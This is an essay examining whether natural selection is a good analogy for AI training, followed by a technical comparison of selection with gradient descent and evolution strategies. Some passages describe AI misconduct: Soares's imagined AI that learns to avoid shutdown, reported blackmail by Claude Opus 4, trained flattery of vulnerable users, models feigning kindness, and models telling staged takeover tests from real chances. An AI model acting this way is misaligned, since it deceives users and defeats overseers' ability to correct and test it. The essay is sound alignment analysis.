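Natural selection favours genes only for their effect on inclusive genetic fitness. Yet it produced people who want good food, friends, music and much else, and who use contraception. If selection for one thing can produce creatures that want other things, then training an AI to be helpful might produce an AI that wants something other than to help. Yudkowsky and Soares make this case, which AI Frontiers describes as a cautionary tale, in "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of their book. Their argument has the following steps.

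1. Natural selection shaped humans by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans came to want many things, and hardly anyone wants inclusive genetic fitness.
3. Training shapes an AI in a similar way, by a criterion that its developers choose.
4. A capable AI may therefore come to want things that its developers did not choose.

Critics mostly accept the conclusion as worded here, but they object when "may" becomes "almost certainly will". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes an example from the book, where Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

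Most of the disagreement concerns the third premise. A person has a genome and a brain that learns, while an AI has training code and weights. The argument's conclusion depends on whether one compares the weights to the genome or to the brain.

### From condoms to the sharp left turn

Yudkowsky has used the argument since at least 2007. In an essay that year, now on the site Read the Sequences, he imagined evolution as a fairy obsessed with how many copies a gene produces, and wondered why she had created brains that would invent condoms.

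*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap holds water in very well but is not an optimiser, although its designer was. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for weights that reduce the loss. The network it finds may work without searching, as the bottle cap does, or it may run a search of its own. The paper calls a network that runs its own search a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and the process that trained it the base optimiser.

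A network can learn a different objective from the one it was trained for. Suppose a developer trains a network to reach the door of a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. The network may learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and it will score equally well either way. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, a network that learned to look for red things will still navigate skilfully, but it will walk past the door.

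Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an illustration from another field. A plant follows rules that natural selection built into it, whereas a person can pursue a goal by means that played no part in human evolution, such as building a computer. That goal may also differ from the one selection favoured, as when people decide not to have children. In a footnote, they call this "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

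They also offered a reason, separate from the analogy, why training might produce a network that searches. Suppose the network must cope with N situations that each need a different strategy. Training supplies P bits of optimisation, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate strategies. It costs f(x) of these bits to produce a network that can supply x bits by itself in whatever situation it meets, and training spreads the rest over all N situations. Each situation then receives

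(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. If f(x) is simply 1,000x, for example, then raising x by one costs each situation 1,000/N bits and gains it one bit. Search therefore pays once there are more than 1,000 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it gives a plausible account of why plants get by on simple rules while animals with nervous systems work things out as they go. It says nothing about which goal the search will serve.

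In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares added the forecast that an AI will at some point become able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering that lie far outside its training, and that the good behaviour its developers had seen until then will not carry over. He calls this the sharp left turn. In his analogy with evolution, apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, since they could not reason about genetic fitness. Their human descendants can, but they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of fitness. They invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about fitness.

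Soares explains this by saying that very different tasks all teach a learner to reason accurately, but accurate reasoning is useful for almost any goal, so abilities converge and goals do not. In an imagined example, a company called OpenMind trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral questions correctly. This works until the AI becomes generally capable, realises that a shutdown would interfere with whatever it is pursuing, and starts to avoid one. Soares does not count correct answers to moral questions as evidence against the forecast. He acknowledges that this makes the forecast hard to test and that sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late.

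The 2025 book and its online companion focus more on how an AI acquires the wrong goals. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the companion, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of squirrels, which hoard nuts without planning to survive the winter or breed in spring. A squirrel that planned would need concepts of winter, food and mating, and its ancestors had to survive many winters before any brain could hold those concepts. An urge to hide nuts was much easier for selection to find. They expect gradient descent to settle on similar shortcuts, and suspect that it already has. Developers often trained chatbots on signals that rewarded flattery, and some chatbots now seem to have a basic urge to flatter, even when the user is close to psychosis. The training data did not distinguish between helping people and getting them to say they were helped.

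### Where to put the genome

All these versions compare natural selection to gradient descent. Hubinger and colleagues observe that selection acts on DNA while gradient descent acts on weights, so the weights correspond to the genome. In this analogy, what a person learns in a lifetime corresponds to in-context learning. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has also compared pretraining to a crude form of evolution.

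The journalist Robert Wright explained this mapping to Mounk in 2026. If a mutation strengthens a connection between neurons and so helps people survive and reproduce, the stronger connection will tend to persist. Training similarly keeps the changes in connection strength that improve a model's predictions. Wright acknowledged that the changes in training are not random, and compared this to evolution as Lamarck imagined it. He still called training a process of trial and error, which is a stretch because gradient descent calculates its changes.

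Wright uses the mapping mainly to explain what AI can do. In *Are We Building a God?*, Shermer (2026) summarises the idea as networks finding their own solutions and sometimes recreating abilities that natural selection built into human brains. One can therefore treat the weights as the counterpart of the genome without concluding that AI will have alien goals.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) prefers a different mapping. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Using the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man, Byrnes compares the human genome to the code that sets up and trains the player, learning within a lifetime to the training, and an adult's way of thinking and acting to the trained player. The engineers who wrote the code take the place of evolution.

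| In biology | If the genome matches the weights | If the genome matches the training code |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers who write and revise the code |
| Genome | Weights | Code, including the architecture and the reward |
| Learning within a lifetime | In-context learning | Training |
| What an adult knows and wants | The model's state partway through a task | The trained weights |

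Byrnes based his forecast of AGI on how engineers work. He argued that automated search is a good way to find a program that takes little compute to run but is very complicated, such as one that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run but are built on a few simple principles, so people design them by hand. Byrnes expected AGI to be a learning algorithm that keeps changing itself while in use, and doubted that a model like GPT-3, whose weights stay fixed in use, would be enough. Models with fixed weights have since become far more capable than GPT-3, which makes the other mapping look more plausible than it did in 2021.

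Neither mapping fully fits a current language model. What a model learns in a conversation never enters its weights, much as what identical twins learn never enters the genome they share. But the weights also hold facts about Paris and the rules of chess, which people store in their brains rather than in their genomes.

### Sugar and sucralose in both mappings

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson lists ice cream, the artificial sweetener sucralose and sex with contraception among the tastes that the book presents as hard to predict in advance. Sucralose best shows what the choice of mapping changes.

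Sweet foods usually provided calories for our ancestors, so genes that linked a sweet taste to pleasure led people to eat what they needed. Such genes could evolve fairly easily because taste buds and a reward system already existed, while genes for a concept of nutrition would have been much harder to evolve. Sucralose tastes sweet but supplies almost no calories. Many people like it anyway, and some choose it because it has so few.

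Suppose first that the genome corresponds to the weights. Gradient descent favoured networks that obtained calories, and produced one that seeks sweetness, which worked equally well in training. The difference between the two goals showed only after training, when the network encountered sucralose, which is sweet but provides no calories. Tests in the training environment could not have revealed the difference, because everything sweet there was also nourishing. A developer who reasons from this version will worry that a model has a fully formed desire for the wrong thing, and that good results in training are weak evidence about whether it does.

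If the genome corresponds to the training code, it sets up a brain that learns and a reward for sweetness, rather than a finished desire for diet cola. Someone who has never tasted sucralose doesn't crave it. When a person drinks diet cola, the sweetness triggers the reward, and the brain strengthens whatever led to the drink. The person learns to want exactly what was rewarded. As far as fitness is concerned, the mistake is in the reward, which is for sweetness instead of nourishment.

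The AI researcher Quintin Pope concluded from a similar account of ice cream that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. Pope acknowledged that this is not easy. Developers often train a second network to supply the reward, and they do not know exactly what it rewards. Still, this problem is more manageable than a hidden desire. A developer can let a model try the equivalent of sucralose during training, see whether it collects the reward, and change the reward if it does. Someone who knew that people find sweetness rewarding could also have predicted that they would like a harmless sweet powder.

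Hubinger and colleagues call it an inner alignment problem when a network acquires the wrong goal under the right training criterion, and an outer alignment problem when the criterion differs from what the developers wanted. Which problem sucralose illustrates depends on how we map evolution onto AI training.

Under the second mapping, human learning also produces goals that differ from the reward that shaped them, but here the difference is reassuring. Pope imagined a button that would give a person the greatest possible reward but kill a relative they love. Most people would refuse to press it, because they have come to care about the relative and not about reward as such.

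### Do people care about their genes?

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), a critical essay, objects that natural selection has no aims, so it may seem odd to fault humans for not sharing them. The essay also offers a way around this objection, which is to treat inclusive fitness as something like a loss function and ask whether people want to do well on it.

The essay's better objection is that selection works on genes in Gregor Mendel's sense, units of heredity that affect traits, rather than on genes as stretches of DNA. An animal that filled its cells with spare copies of its genome would make more DNA but gain nothing. Since most people hope there will be future people much like themselves, they are at least partly aligned with the criterion by which selection shaped them.

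Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *A lot of people want kids* by imagining a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery and makes the child immune to disease. They think most parents would eventually welcome it. Soares similarly asks in an earlier essay, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, whether people would protest if their children were going to move to silicon. These examples show that people do not value DNA as a molecule. The examples are less effective against the critical essay, because children without DNA could still inherit their parents' traits and pass them on.

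Human behaviour is stronger evidence that people do not care about fitness above all else. They reproduce much more than they would by chance, but much less than they could. Sperm and egg banks pay their donors, whereas someone who cared most about fitness would pay to donate. Most tyrants did not use their power to have thousands of children, and birth rates are falling.

The essay suggests that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left fewer humans alive today, since people with other interests built the industrial economies that feed billions. That may be true, but nobody can check it, and it would only show that wanting other things can for a time increase fitness more than wanting fitness itself. Yudkowsky and Soares think this period is ending, because people have so far accepted almost every technology that gives them more of what they like but reduces reproduction. They expect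 that an AI that cared about kindness the way people care about fitness would find its own equivalent of birth control.

### Reward circuits and finished values

Genes build a brain with certain rewards, and experience then shapes the details of what an adult wants. Barnett and colleagues argue that this undermines the analogy between evolution and training. Selection can change behaviour only through the genome, which contains nothing an organism learns, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network that produces the behaviour. They compare selection to tuning a program that trains a network, and say that such indirect tuning should be expected to produce surprises. Human learning is more like training, and it is fairly predictable. A child who grows up where everyone regards lending at interest as immoral will very probably come to think so too.

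Pope added that selection could not have made people want inclusive genetic fitness in any case. Selection needs variation, and no early human had the concept, so none could have wanted it slightly more than others did. Hubinger and colleagues had similarly argued that early humans could not have inferred from their senses that DNA existed. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a lot of text about honesty, helpfulness and what its developers want, so it can learn these concepts and training can attach motives to them.

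In 2022 Pope roughly estimated how much different sources of evidence should count when judging how goals relate to training criteria, giving about 60% to human learning, 4% to human evolution and the rest to other sources, such as economics and machine learning results. Pope later shifted much of the total to machine learning itself. These figures are guesses, but the shift makes sense because researchers can repeat training experiments, which they can't do with human evolution.

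Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the two processes differ, but argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that the difference makes matters worse. A genome is too small to contain a complete guide to lying. Our ancestors had to seem honest and friendly long before they were clever enough to know when deception was safe, and the simplest way to seem friendly was to be friendly. Gradient descent has room for a vast number of separate patterns of conversation, so it can make a model seem friendly without making it friendly. A model can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk, and it may likewise imitate kindness without being kind.

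This is a good reason not to expect human values to appear in AI by themselves, but it also weakens the original argument. If gradient descent differs so much from natural selection that human friendliness would not carry over to AI, then the human failure to care about fitness might not carry over either. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves recommend care with biological analogies for this reason.

Soares also replies to Pope that understanding a criterion is different from wanting to satisfy it. People have understood inclusive fitness for decades, yet clever people are not eager to rewire their brains to eat only in order to reproduce. Pope could reply that people learned the concept too late, when their rewards were already in place, whereas a language model learns about human wishes during pretraining, before most of the training that shapes its conduct. The human case cannot settle this,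 because no human had the concept from the start.

Barnett and colleagues also ask which view has the better record. The book's companion supports its claim of alien drives with a list of real misbehaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, Grok's antisemitic outbursts and ChatGPT's flattery. Barnett and colleagues point out that these are all familiar human behaviours. Emergent misalignment fits their reading, since the models in those experiments seemed to take on a kind of character familiar from their training text. This is only moderately reassuring because, as a reader of the essay objected, plenty of humans would be dangerous if they were far more capable than everyone else.

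### What made humans leap ahead

The sharp left turn depends heavily on the first mapping, in which a process like evolution suddenly produces something that improves much faster than the process does. Soares points out that humans came to fly faster, higher and with more cargo than any other animal, though evolution never selected them for being good rocket engineers.

Pope attributes this leap to culture. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only slight genetic changes reach the next generation. Once people could teach their children, learning began to accumulate. If a brain makes two adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. Pope calculated that even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture changes about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

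AI development does not waste learning in this way. To do so, a company would have to train enormous numbers of networks from scratch, delete them all, change its training code slightly and start again. Companies instead use most of the computation for a new model to train it, and they already train it on humanity's accumulated writing. Soares had encountered the argument about culture before, and declined to debate it in the 2022 essay.

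Pope's explanation removes only one reason to expect a sudden leap. Pope accepted that progress could still speed up if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. Pope expected most methods for making AI behave well to keep working through such a period, because they had worked through many earlier improvements in AI. But human researchers made those improvements and could check their work at each step.

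In a later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes compares the claim that abilities generalise further than alignment with the opposite claim, and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI. Soares imagines an AI that works things out for itself, while those who expect good behaviour to carry over often imagine one that people continue to correct. Byrnes concludes mostly pessimistically, so replacing the evolution analogy with a better one does not guarantee a more optimistic forecast.

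### Breeding instead of evolution

Some critics still compare the weights to a genome, but they compare training to selective breeding rather than natural selection. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks breeding is the better comparison because people can shape training on purpose. If humans were bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he expects they would be so across the range of behaviour that humans now show. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept supervising the breeding, it might not fail until the humans it produced had abilities far beyond those of people today.

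Dogs are the obvious evidence that selective breeding can produce the traits breeders want. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face triggers a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and most of the breeds that do so more often were bred for aggression. Breeders wanted companionship and work from dogs and largely got both, so it would be strange to call the breeding a failure because dogs do not try to maximise their genetic fitness.

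However, nobody has bred a dog that is cleverer than its owner. A superintelligent dog might be devoted to human company and still prefer to replace actual people with more attentive owners. Breeders also get traits they did not intend, such as the breathing problems that came with the flat faces they wanted in pugs and bulldogs.

A member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's staff, speaking personally, replied to Christiano with an analogy to tigers. Tigers are bright orange, but their prey can barely tell orange from green. Selection therefore hid tigers from the animals that mattered and left them conspicuous to anyone with better colour vision. Developers likewise select only for what they can measure, so a model may have traits that their tests do not detect.

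According to research on how networks generalise, gradient descent tends to find weights that compute simple functions, even when many other weights fit the training data equally well. Purposeless quirks should therefore be rarer than if training picked at random among all the weights that fit. But a simple function may still be the wrong one. A network that looks for red things is no more complicated than one that looks for doors, and only better training mazes would distinguish the two.

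Breeding is also less precise than training, because a breeder must wait for a useful variant to appear and can influence behaviour only through the genome. In this respect, training a network is more like training a puppy than breeding dogs. On the second mapping, the company that revises its code, data and rewards from one model to the next corresponds to the breeder.

### How much the analogy has to carry

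The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed the book, said that evolution illustrates that training doesn't automatically produce the intended behaviour in new situations, but is a poor guide to how hard that problem is. No one was guiding evolution to produce creatures that would keep maximising fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas AI developers do try to produce models that behave well in them. Developers can watch a model in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave, and shape its behaviour in detail. They can also look inside it to a limited extent, and they can train against a desire for power, whereas natural selection strongly favoured the urge to reproduce.

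Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, answered that MacAskill had treated the analogy as the chapter's whole argument. On Gillen's reading, evolution supports only the claim that the link between a training environment and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood, even within one training run. On this reading, the book's pessimism also depends on the premises that some of the complications are hard to notice and hard to correct, and that some may appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares do write that the situation would be different if all the complications "were visible early, and had easy solutions".

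Gillen is right that the book contains the further premises, and the debate should be about those. But MacAskill's list is relevant to them, because varied testing can help developers notice complications and detailed shaping can help correct them. Another reader objected that Gillen had limited the analogy to a single automated training run, when in practice developers inspect the results and adjust the process, and that the book does not carefully distinguish the two. If the analogy covers only what happens between two inspections, it cannot show that the inspections will fail.

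An AI that went from answering questions to having real power over people would have many more ways to get what it wants, much as humans did when they moved from foraging to industry. Developers cannot rehearse this change convincingly, because a capable model might see through a staged opportunity to take over, just as a person would hardly believe an offer to become emperor of the galaxy. This worry draws on human history, but it depends on whether a model can tell a test from a real opportunity, whatever part of the AI we compare to the genome.

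### What both mappings allow

A process that selects by one criterion can produce an agent with different goals, as evolution did with humans. One example is enough to prove that this is possible, whichever mapping one prefers. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this but maintains that evolution can show little more.

The sucralose example supports a slightly more specific claim, that knowing where a desire came from does not remove it. A dieter may know why humans evolved a taste for sugar and still want the sweet drink. The point holds whether the dieter's knowledge is compared to something a model reads in its input or something it learns in training. Developers therefore can't count on a model to correct its own goals just because it is clever enough to understand what they meant. They may be able to train it to care about what they meant, but evolution provides no evidence about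 whether that would work, because nothing like that training happened during human evolution.

Part of the argument does not depend on evolution. A low loss shows that a network does well on its training data, but not how, and two networks that agree on all of that data may disagree elsewhere. The example of the red doors shows this as well as the example of condoms does, and it doesn't require deciding what corresponds to DNA.

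Experiments are the way to find out how often trained networks acquire unwanted goals and how serious those goals are. The critical essay compares relying on evolution for this to estimating the casualties of a war in progress from the average of past wars. A broad comparison may have been worth using when people knew little about how trained networks behave, but even poor evidence about the networks themselves is now better. Unwanted goals are also not necessarily dangerous, and Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* disputes the book's step from unwanted goals to dangerous ones.

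## Natural selection and gradient descent as ways of storing information

Comparing a network's weights to a genome also means comparing gradient descent to natural selection. Although natural selection works through births and deaths and gradient descent works through calculus, the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut proved in 2022 that they are alike in a simplified case. If mutations are random and very small, the ones that survive selection change a genome, on average, in the same direction as a gradient step would. Some people use this similarity to predict what AI will want, but Sourbut's result is about how a score, such as fitness or loss, shapes a list of numbers.

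### From mutations to a gradient step

Sourbut imagines a single-celled organism that divides in two. One of the offspring is an exact copy of the parent and the other has a mutation. In time one of the two lines dies out, and the survivor is the parent in the next round. The proof assumes the following:

- The genome is a list of numbers, x, of fixed length, and each number can take any value.
- A fixed function, f(x), gives the fitness of every genome.
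- A mutation adds a very small random change, m, to the genome, and every direction of change is equally likely.
- Each organism has one parent and gets no genes from anyone else.
- The fitter of the two offspring is more likely to win.

A simple version of the derivation starts with the difference in fitness between the mutant and its sibling. When m is small, this is about m · g. Here g is the gradient, the list of slopes of f with respect to each number in the genome, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The mutant's chance of winning is then about

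½ + k(m · g)

where k is larger the more strictly selection favours the fitter offspring. The opposite mutation, −m, is equally likely to occur, but its chance of winning is only ½ − k(m · g). If we weight the two mutations by how often they win, they do not quite cancel:

(½ + k(m · g)) m − (½ − k(m · g)) m = 2k(m · g) m

It remains to average over all directions. For every mutation that leans to one side of the gradient, an equally successful one leans to the other side, so the sideways movements cancel and leave

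average change = 2kσ² g

where σ² is the variance of the mutations in any one number. This is a gradient step with a step size, or learning rate, of 2kσ². The only difference is that selection climbs towards higher fitness while training descends towards lower loss.

The average winning mutation can be much smaller than any actual mutation. For example, a genome might be a single number with a fitness slope of 2 and mutations of either +0.01 or −0.01. The logistic function, a common formula for such contests, gives the first mutant a 50.5% chance of beating its sibling and the second a 49.5% chance. The average winning mutation is then +0.0001, a hundredth of the size of each actual mutation. After 100 winning mutations, the genome has typically made 0.01 of progress and wandered about 0.1 at random. It takes about 10,000 winning mutations for the progress to match the random wandering.

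One reader objected to Sourbut's description of the process as stochastic gradient descent, the version of gradient descent that developers use in practice. This method estimates the slopes from a small random batch of training examples, so its randomness comes from the data. If two weights matter in the same examples, sampling errors cause correlated changes in them, whereas random mutations change them independently. Sourbut accepted the example but answered that organisms also encounter a random sample of environments, so a fuller model of evolution could contain similar correlations.

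Others have reached related results from established models in biology. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) found a limiting case in which evolutionary algorithms and stochastic gradient descent are equivalent. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) shows that many standard training methods, with the right kind of random noise added, count as faithful simulations of the evolution of whole populations that reproduce asexually. This more general result still doesn't quite cover the way most language models are trained, because Adam, a method their developers commonly use, does not qualify without a change to its momentum, a running average of past slopes that it adds to each step.

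### Variance as a learning rate

Biologists had an equation of this form long before anyone trained a large neural network. Breeders predict how much a trait will change from how strongly they select for it and how much of its variation is heritable. In the 1970s Russell Lande put this relationship in terms of a slope:

change in the mean = G × slope of log mean fitness

G is the heritable variance of the trait, and the slope measures how fast the logarithm of the population's mean fitness rises as the trait's mean increases. Grimmer calls the equation "literally gradient ascent".

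Suppose the beak depth of some finches has a heritable variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2 millimetres), and the slope is 0.5 per millimetre. The mean depth will increase by 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 millimetres in one generation. A weight in a network would also move by 0.02 if its slope were 0.5 and the learning rate were 0.04. Nobody has to calculate the slope for the finches, because birds with deeper beaks leave more offspring.

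With several traits, G becomes a table that also shows how the traits vary together. If birds with deep beaks also tend to have long ones, with a covariance of 0.02, the same selection for depth lengthens the average beak by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 millimetres, even if length has no effect on survival. Pleiotropic genes can cause this covariance. In plain gradient descent, by contrast, a weight with a slope of zero does not change. Some more advanced training methods multiply the slopes by a table, and Grimmer connects these methods, among others, with evolution.

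An engineer chooses the learning rate, but a population's variance depends on its own history. Selection tends to use it up, since the variants that do worse disappear, and mutation replenishes it. Grimmer's noise rule keeps account of this. If new mutations add a variance of μ² in each generation, and the variance within a lineage goes from V to V′, then the lineage's average drifts at random with variance

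μ² − (V′ − V)

to a first approximation. Whatever variation mutation supplies must either widen the spread within the lineage or move its average.

Variation also limits how fast a population can learn, in the sense of information theory. According to *information geometry 16*, a page by the mathematician John Baez, the square of the rate at which a population learns equals the variance of its fitness. A population whose members are all equally fit therefore learns nothing, and doubling the rate takes four times the variance.

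### The cost of blind search

A gradient step changes every weight in the direction that reduces the loss, while a mutation changes them at random. The difference is small for a genome of two or three numbers but very large for a large network.

Take a random step of length 1 in a space of d dimensions. The squares of its d components add up to 1 and no direction is special, so the square of its component along the gradient is on average 1/d. The component itself is therefore typically about

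1/√d

In a model with a million parameters, a mutation typically changes fitness by about a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it lowers fitness. For a model with 4 billion weights, the figure is about one part in 63,000.

One could avoid the guesswork by changing each weight separately and measuring the effect, but a network with a million weights would require about a million runs. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the slopes in gradient descent, gets all of them by working backwards through the network once, which takes only as much computation as a few ordinary runs. It works only if every step between the weights and the loss is known and has a usable slope. An organism's chances of reproducing depend on its body, its neighbours and the weather, so nothing in nature could carry out such a calculation. Natural selection makes up for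 some of the inefficiency of guessing by testing very large numbers of mutants at once.

### Bits per generation

The physicist David MacKay estimated in 1999 how much information selection can store in a genome. If mutation is the only source of variation, a whole population gains at most roughly one bit per generation. If half of all offspring survive, for example, selection picks one of two candidates, which supplies one bit however many genes the candidates carry.

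MacKay found that a sexually reproducing population can gain on the order of √G bits per generation, where G now stands for the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of 100 million bits, that would be about 10,000 bits. The square root comes from the variation between individuals. If each bit is good or bad at random, the number of good bits varies between individuals by around ½√G, or 5,000 in this case. Keeping the better half of the offspring raises the average by a substantial part of that spread, and recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes, creates new variation in the next generation.

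Robert Worden had calculated in 1995 that selection adds only a small fraction of a bit per generation to the information the genome expresses in any given part of the phenotype, with or without sex. He later replied to MacKay that the higher figure depends on the unrealistic assumption that every good bit adds the same amount to fitness regardless of the others. Genes such as *eyeless* do not work like that, so MacKay's figure for sexual species is better read as an upper limit for a favourable case. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* derives more general limits, which depend on the size of the population and on how much its members differ in fitness.

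Pretraining supplies much more information than evolution does. If a language model gave a probability of 1/8 to the word that came next, seeing that word supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits. One batch can contain millions of words, though much of this information never ends up in the weights. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards, can supply nearly as little information as evolution. When the reward only marks a finished answer as right or wrong, it supplies at most one bit, even if the answer is ten pages long.

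### Where the equivalence fails

DNA is a sequence of separate letters, so strictly speaking fitness has no gradient over DNA sequences. Grimmer replies that biologists have always used continuous quantities to describe the evolution of traits such as height, because these traits vary almost continuously. This seems a fair reply for traits influenced by many genes, but less so for a single mutation that disables an enzyme.

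Sourbut's proof extends to larger populations if each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one appears, but in real populations many mutations are spreading at once. In a large asexual population, for example, several helpful mutations may arise at about the same time in different individuals. Their descendants can't combine mutations from separate lineages, so the lineages compete and most of the mutations are lost.

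Recombination solves this problem by bringing helpful mutations together in one child. Sourbut argues that the average change again follows the gradient if the whole population interbreeds and mutations are too small to affect one another's value. The first condition rules out a species splitting into two, and the second rules out genes that are useful only in combination. The geneticist Sewall Wright thought such combinations were important and worried that mating would break them up. Ordinary training does not break up combinations of weights that work well together, because the weights stay in the same network.

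Fitness also changes as the population changes. When males are rare, parents with more sons tend to have more grandchildren, but this advantage disappears as males become common. The population settles at a stable mixture without having maximized any fixed measure of fitness. Sourbut compares cases like this with training a program against copies of itself. Pretraining on a fixed collection of text is much closer to the assumptions of the proof.

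The most important difference for storage is how each process assigns credit. Natural selection acts on an organism's whole genome, so if an organism carries one helpful mutation and three slightly harmful ones, its success spreads all four. Gradient descent computes a separate slope for each weight, so it can raise one weight and lower its neighbour in the same step. Recombination separates the effects of mutations more slowly, by placing the same mutation in many different genomes over the generations. This largely explains why MacKay's estimate is so much higher for sexual species.

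### One language model trained both ways

Experimenters can now compare blind variation and gradients directly by starting from the same language model. The blind method is called evolution strategies. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied it to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion of them. In each round they made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to the weights of each copy, and scored the copies on a task. They then updated the original weights θ by

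θ(new) = θ + α · (1/30) · Σ Zᵢ εᵢ

where εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Zᵢ is how many standard deviations its score lay above or below the average, and α sets the size of the step. The original thus moves towards the noise in the better copies and away from the noise in the worse ones. No copy survives the round, so the method resembles a population that pools all its mutations more than it resembles one amoeba replacing another.

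The main task, Countdown, is to combine a few given numbers to reach a target number, for instance 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, started at 10.0% accuracy. Evolution strategies raised this to 60.5%, while two gradient-based reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, reached 20.1% and at most 32.5% with the same number of evaluations. In the smallest model, with half a billion weights, accuracy rose from 0.1% to 14.4% with evolution strategies and to at most 0.5% with the other methods. Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings of the reinforcement learning methods for each model but used the same settings for evolution strategies on every model.

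These results surprised many people because earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million weights. Part of the explanation may be that the comparison was with reinforcement learning, which also had only a score for each finished answer, rather than with pretraining, where gradient descent gets a correction for every word. Fine-tuning also starts from a model that already has most of the abilities it needs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that relatively few directions in the space of weights matter for such tasks, and that adding noise to the weights smooths out a jagged reward.

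In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) looked at what the two kinds of training did to the weights. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has about 4 billion weights, on four tasks, with 200 examples of each.

| Task | Accuracy before training | Evolution strategies, 300 rounds | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 78.6% | 74.5% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 74.0% | 68.8% |
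| Chemistry | 63.4% | 76.5% | 74.9% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7% | 88.1% | 86.6% |

The scores are much closer than in the earlier study, so the large lead that Qiu and colleagues reported probably depended on the models and settings they used. But the two methods changed the weights very differently. In a second experiment, the same model learned the four tasks one after another, with 100 rounds of evolution strategies for each. After Countdown, evolution strategies had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO had, and the ratio stayed between 87 and 107 for the remaining tasks. GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost exactly where they were, while evolution strategies left 2% to 4%. The overall changes made by the two methods were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of around 0.0001.

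Almost all the extra distance is random wandering. If the scores had no connection with the noise, T rounds with N copies would be expected to move d weights by a squared distance of

α²Td / N

For Countdown, α was 0.00075, T was 100, N was 30 and d was about 4 billion. These values give a squared distance of 7,500, or a distance of about 87, and Hoy and colleagues measured 87.28. By their theory, the part of each step that follows the gradient accounts for only about 8 billionths of the squared distance, even under the most favourable assumptions. That was enough to improve the model on the task, because the useful parts of successive steps add up, while most of the random movement is in directions that hardly affect the task. When Hoy and colleagues blended the two trained models in various proportions, accuracy changed smoothly and never collapsed.

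The wandering did some harm. By the end of the four tasks, the model's score on a test of general knowledge had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found more serious forgetting in smaller models, and linked it to larger changes that affect more of the weights. Evidently, changes that do nothing for one task can damage something else the model has learned.

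### What a similar process leaves behind

Sourbut's equation does not depend on what the numbers in x are for. They could be weights, beak depths or the dimensions of a bridge, and selection would push them up the slope in the same way. The likeness between the processes therefore cannot show that weights and genomes store the same kind of thing. The model that Qiu and colleagues trained by random variation runs on the same software as its counterpart trained with gradients, and is no more like a genome. Sourbut also leans towards Byrnes's mapping, in which the genome corresponds to what sets up the training, not to the finished network.

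Someone who accepts that genes carry information in Maynard Smith's functional sense has a good reason to say the same of weights, even though gradient descent does not select among copies. If natural selection and gradient descent both move numbers in the direction that improves a score, it would be odd to say that only one of them can leave numbers that are there because of what they do. However, there is still no obvious counterpart to Shea's consumer.

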